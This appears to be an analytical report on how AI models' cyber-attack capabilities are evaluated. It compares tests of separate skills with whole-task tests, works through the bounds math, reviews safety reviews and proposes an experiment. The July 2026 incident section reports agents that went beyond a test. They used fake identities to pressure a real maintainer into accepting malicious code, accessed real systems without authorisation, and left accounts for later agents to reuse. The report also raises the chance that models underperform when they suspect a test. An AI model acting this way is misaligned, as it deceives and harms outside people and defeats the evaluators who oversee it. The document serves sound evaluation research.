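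If a model lacks a skill, one inexpensive test could settle whether it is dangerous, which is the most convenient result for a developer, but this depends above all on the skill having no substitute. Suppose an attacker needs a working exploit to enter a network, and a model can write one 2% of the time. If there is no other way in, the whole attack succeeds at most 2% of the time. If the model can also talk an employee into giving up a password 30% of the time, and the two methods fail independently, the attacker gets in 31% of the time by trying both (1 − 0.98 × 0.7). An evaluator can't learn from a test of exploit writing whether the second method exists.

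A skill that seems to be missing may only be unreliable. A model that fails all 50 attempts at a step could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who could try the step twenty times would succeed at least once about 70% of the time.

A model that has every skill a task requires may still be unable to combine them, so the evaluator can conclude only that the danger is possible. This is still a useful warning, because the main remaining protection is the difficulty of combining the skills, which a good scaffold or an experienced user could overcome without any change to the model. The sensible response is to test the whole task or, if no such test exists, to assume that someone will find a way to combine the skills.

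A model may fail a whole task because it ran out of tokens, refused part of the work or had a poor scaffold. Starace therefore treats any score from a single scaffold as an estimate for that scaffold only. A model may also fail by chance. After ten failures in ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 attempts without a success. At $168 each, the median price of a completed attack on AISI's hardest range, those attempts would cost about $50,000.

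Completing a whole task is much stronger evidence of what a model can do than scores on separate skills. It proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, and the evaluator doesn't need a theory of how skills combine. If a model completes an attack despite scoring badly on a supposedly necessary skill, either the skill wasn't necessary or the test measured it badly. But success may not carry over to a real target, since most cyber ranges have no defenders and some give the agent a foothold at the start.

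Part tests are therefore most informative when a model fails them, and whole-task tests when it succeeds.

### How little part scores determine

Suppose a task has five parts, all of them necessary, and a model succeeds at each part 80% of the time. In 100 attempts at the whole task, the model fails each part 20 times. If no two of these failures fall in the same attempt, every attempt contains one failure and the model never completes the task. If all five parts fail in the same 20 attempts, the model completes the task 80 times. The scores on the separate parts therefore show only that the model's success rate on the whole task is between 0% and 80%.

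The same reasoning works for any scores. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model gets part i right, and P the chance that it gets every part right in the same attempt. The chance that at least one part fails can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances of failure, which gives a lower limit for P. The whole also can't succeed more often than its least reliable part, which gives an upper limit:

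max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P ≤ min(pᵢ)

If a task requires all five of its parts to succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chances of failure add up to 25%, so the whole task succeeds between 75% and 95% of the time. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

| Score on each of five parts | Lowest possible success | If failures are independent | Highest possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
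| 0.6 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When the scores are high, the product rule gives almost the lowest possible result, so a model can easily do better than the rule predicts without correcting any mistakes.

The lower limit is also a strict test for an integration gap. The hypothetical model A described earlier scored 0.95 on each of five parts but completed the whole task only 40% of the time, well below its limit of 75%. If it had scored 0.8 on each part, the limit would be zero and the test would be useless, because even total failure on the whole task would be compatible with the skills working as well as they did separately.

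For long tasks, the limits on the overall success rate are even further apart. If a task has 32 necessary steps, each step has to work 98.4% of the time to guarantee that the task succeeds at least half the time. If each step works 96% of the time, the task could succeed between 0% and 96% of the time.

Scores on tests of separate skills are also uncertain. If a model gets 19 out of 20 questions right on each of five tests, its true rate on any of them could be as low as 75%. If it were 75% on all five, the model might never complete a task that needs all five skills, so the 75% lower limit for the whole task would no longer hold.

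Even these wide limits assume that the model is as reliable in the task as in the test. If the messy record of a long operation lowers each rate from 95% to 85%, the guaranteed minimum success rate for the whole task falls from 75% to 25%. The success rate can also exceed the upper limit, because a model that retries a step or finds a way around it can succeed more often than its lowest score on any part.

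*FUSE* is an example of how little a model's result at one stage can reveal about its result at another. It tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted repeated attempts to get dangerous answers, and how usable its answers were when it gave in. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. *FUSE* therefore gives each model a profile of separate results rather than one combined score. With only 12 models, though, even the highest correlation, 0.56, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.86. *FUSE* also leaves out long autonomous work and physical execution, so its profiles don't cover the whole task.

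### Google DeepMind's bottleneck approach

The best defence of testing skills separately is that evaluators can choose which skills to test by studying whole attacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind does this. They reviewed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and selected seven common types of attack, such as phishing. They then looked for the stages that require the most resources from attackers.

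To check their list, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google to estimate what it would take a Google security specialist of median skill, working without AI, to repeat each stage of 13 major past attacks. The researchers then converted the estimated working days into money and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
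|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on the final objective | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Under this approach, a part test has to show how much cheaper the model would make an attack for someone who could already do the rest, rather than whether the model could carry out the attack. The costs of the stages add up, so the product rule doesn't apply. On these average shares, a model that did nine-tenths of the weaponisation and reconnaissance would cut the cost of an attack by about half, while one that did all of the installation would cut it by only 3%. A test of one expensive stage can therefore reveal a serious danger even if the model could never run an operation alone, because a person would combine the stages.

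Rodriguez and colleagues matched the bottlenecks to 50 private hacking challenges and tested an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on them. The model solved 11, succeeding on 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection but only 6% of those about exploiting weaknesses. They judged that the model couldn't yet give attackers a breakthrough. The method is still useful, though the scores are long out of date.

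The time a stage takes an expert is a poor measure of how hard it is for a beginner, who might find a stage that takes the expert a day impossible. Estimating difficulty from expert time is therefore better suited to predicting what AI does for skilled groups than what it does for novices.

Bottlenecks also change over time. If AI removed nine-tenths of the cost of weaponisation, exploitation would rise to about 14% of the remaining cost and delivery to about 12%, and both would then count as bottlenecks on average. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in this way and intend to keep updating the analysis. An evaluator who kept testing the old bottleneck would be measuring a skill that no longer limited attackers.

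The list of stages has no entry for coordination. If the hardest part of an attack is deciding which stage to return to after something fails, the experts' estimates would spread that work across the other stages, and no test would target it. Some of the challenges partly make up for this by setting a broad goal in a simulated network, which typically takes several skills at once to achieve. So even the best argument for testing skills separately comes with a few tests of combined skills.

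### What whole-task tests cost

Whole-task tests are expensive mainly because they take a long time to build. AISI spent five months building its hardest range, while a single attack on it costs a few hundred dollars or less. Irregular lists complex design and contamination among the limitations of its full-campaign tests. Contamination occurs when a scenario's solution gets into a model's training data, and the scenario then loses much of its value.

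Small samples also limit what these tests can show. The result that made Claude Mythos Preview famous, three successes in ten attempts, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow that estimate but would still measure performance on only one simulated network. To learn how a model performs on networks in general, evaluators need to test it on more simulated networks, which are expensive to build.

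The tests also become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. By November, the title of a METR publication by Kinniment and colleagues described research abilities as "getting harder to measure".

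When tests stop being informative, developers fall back on weaker evidence. In early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer informative, and the company judged its models' research ability mainly from a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. By August, the company's best task-based tests had saturated as well, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

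A whole-task test that every new model passes still has some value because it shows that the models can do the task, though it can't measure how much more they can do. A test of one part of the task is less useful when every model passes it, because it leaves open whether any of them could complete the whole task.

Most testing problems, such as a small token budget or a poor scaffold, make a model look less dangerous than it is. But most ranges have no defenders, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

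### The July 2026 incident

Whole-task tests can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten of those runs in which agents went beyond the test and took actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

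In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. No agent had broken out of its test environment. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

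Nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they were looking for any way to complete a hard task, and mistakes in the instructions sometimes left no permitted way to do so. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack a forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with these faulty instructions. The mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with workable instructions.

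The incident is relevant to the argument from a missing skill. When the agent couldn't find the intended way through, it looked for a substitute that depended on deceiving strangers, which was never part of the exercise. An evaluator listing the skills needed to solve the range would be unlikely to have listed deception. The attempt is good evidence that capable agents look for such substitutes, but because it failed, it isn't evidence that they work.

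Calculations based on repeated attempts, including those earlier in this section, assume that each attempt starts afresh. That assumption did not hold when later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The earlier agent had also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge.

AISI now allows internet access in its cyber ranges only when there is a positive reason for it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. These changes make the tests safer but slightly less realistic. A real attacker can search the whole internet for substitutes, so a model's failure on a closed network is weaker evidence that it is harmless.

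Deciding to close the network isn't enough either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and Claude was online.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI found newer models did far less of this in follow-up tests. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the models behaved cautiously because they recognised a test. If so, whole-task tests have a further problem, because a model could hold back and fail a range that it would complete if it didn't suspect a test.

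### How safety policies and reviews treat combined abilities

The companies' policies describe dangerous outcomes more than tests, so they allow tests of both separate and combined skills. Google DeepMind's search for a minimal set of dangerous abilities is close to its bottleneck approach. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on access as well as ability, so an evaluator can't apply it by testing the model alone.

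The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four broad risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. It treats a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools as separate sources of those risks. An evaluator who follows the code has to consider these sources together, but still has to decide how they combine.

Developers often base safety arguments on abilities their models lack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines whether its models could cause a catastrophe through aims that nobody intended. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then turns to their aims and the measures that would limit the harm. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

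In October, METR staff examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since it rested only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change any of its own conclusions.

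Limited ability is a legitimate reason to think a model safe, but developers have to check it again with every new model. A developer probably has some warning before models become dangerous if the current model is weak at several necessary skills, but not if it is weak at only one. A developer who relies on this argument should therefore publish which necessary skills are missing, how fast each is improving, and why nothing could replace them.

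Even with good access, it is hard to tell when such an argument no longer holds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive private data from Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

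### An experiment that would separate the rival answers

Existing tests can't show whether danger comes mainly from decisive individual skills, the ability to combine skills, general ability or access. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by choosing models with similar scores on the separate skills and giving them different kinds of help with the same whole task.

Researchers would start with a cyber range that people have already solved and divide it into steps. This would be easier with Irregular's scenarios, which already record the abilities each decision point requires. The test for each step would begin from the exact state that a successful run had reached at that point, so that its score applied to the real step. The researchers would then choose models with nearly equal scores on every step but different scores on general benchmarks.

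Each model would attempt the whole range under five conditions:

1. It gets only the goal and a simple scaffold.
2. It also gets a correct plan, which lists the aim of each step but not the method.
3. Instead of the plan, it gets a ready-made solution to its weakest step.
4. It gets both the plan and the solution.
5. It gets only the goal, but in a scaffold that tracks results and prompts it to check its work.

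In Starace's experiment, one scaffold had a model write a plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. In the test proposed here, a person who had solved the range would write the plan, so that every model got the same one. Tools, permissions and token budgets would stay fixed across the five conditions. A separate comparison could then widen only the permissions.

| Where the danger mainly lies | What the researchers should find |
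|---|---|
| A decisive skill | The ready-made solution raises success sharply, and the plan adds little |
| Integration | Models with equal part scores get different results, and the plan or the scaffold closes most of the gap |
| General ability | Models with higher general scores do better despite equal part scores, whatever help they all receive |
| Access and tools | Wider permissions raise every model's success more than switching to a better model does |

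The answers could easily be mixed. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on four steps and 0.4 on the fifth. The product rule predicts 26% success on the whole task, but the model manages only 10%. If the ready-made solution fixes only the weak step, success rises to 25%. If the plan removes only the integration gap, success rises to 26%. The two kinds of help would look about equally valuable, but together they would raise success to 66%. Researchers would miss this complementarity between a skill and integration without the fourth condition, which provides both kinds of help.

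Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 10% from one of 25% takes about 100 runs per condition, ten times as many as AISI usually reports for a model on a range. Testing five conditions would take 500 runs per model and cost about $84,000 at $168 a run. That is a lot for an academic group but not for a government institute or a large developer.

A plan can reveal technical knowledge as well as the order of the steps, so some runs should include a plan of similar length that names the same techniques in no useful order. Models may get matching scores on one set of part tests by luck, so the researchers should retest them on new items before treating them as equally skilled. The steps must also be hard enough that no model scores close to 100%, because equal scores at the top of a test can hide large differences in skill. The researchers would also need to keep the network closed, put the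 necessary tools inside it beforehand, and reset it after every run so that no agent could use what an earlier one had left behind.
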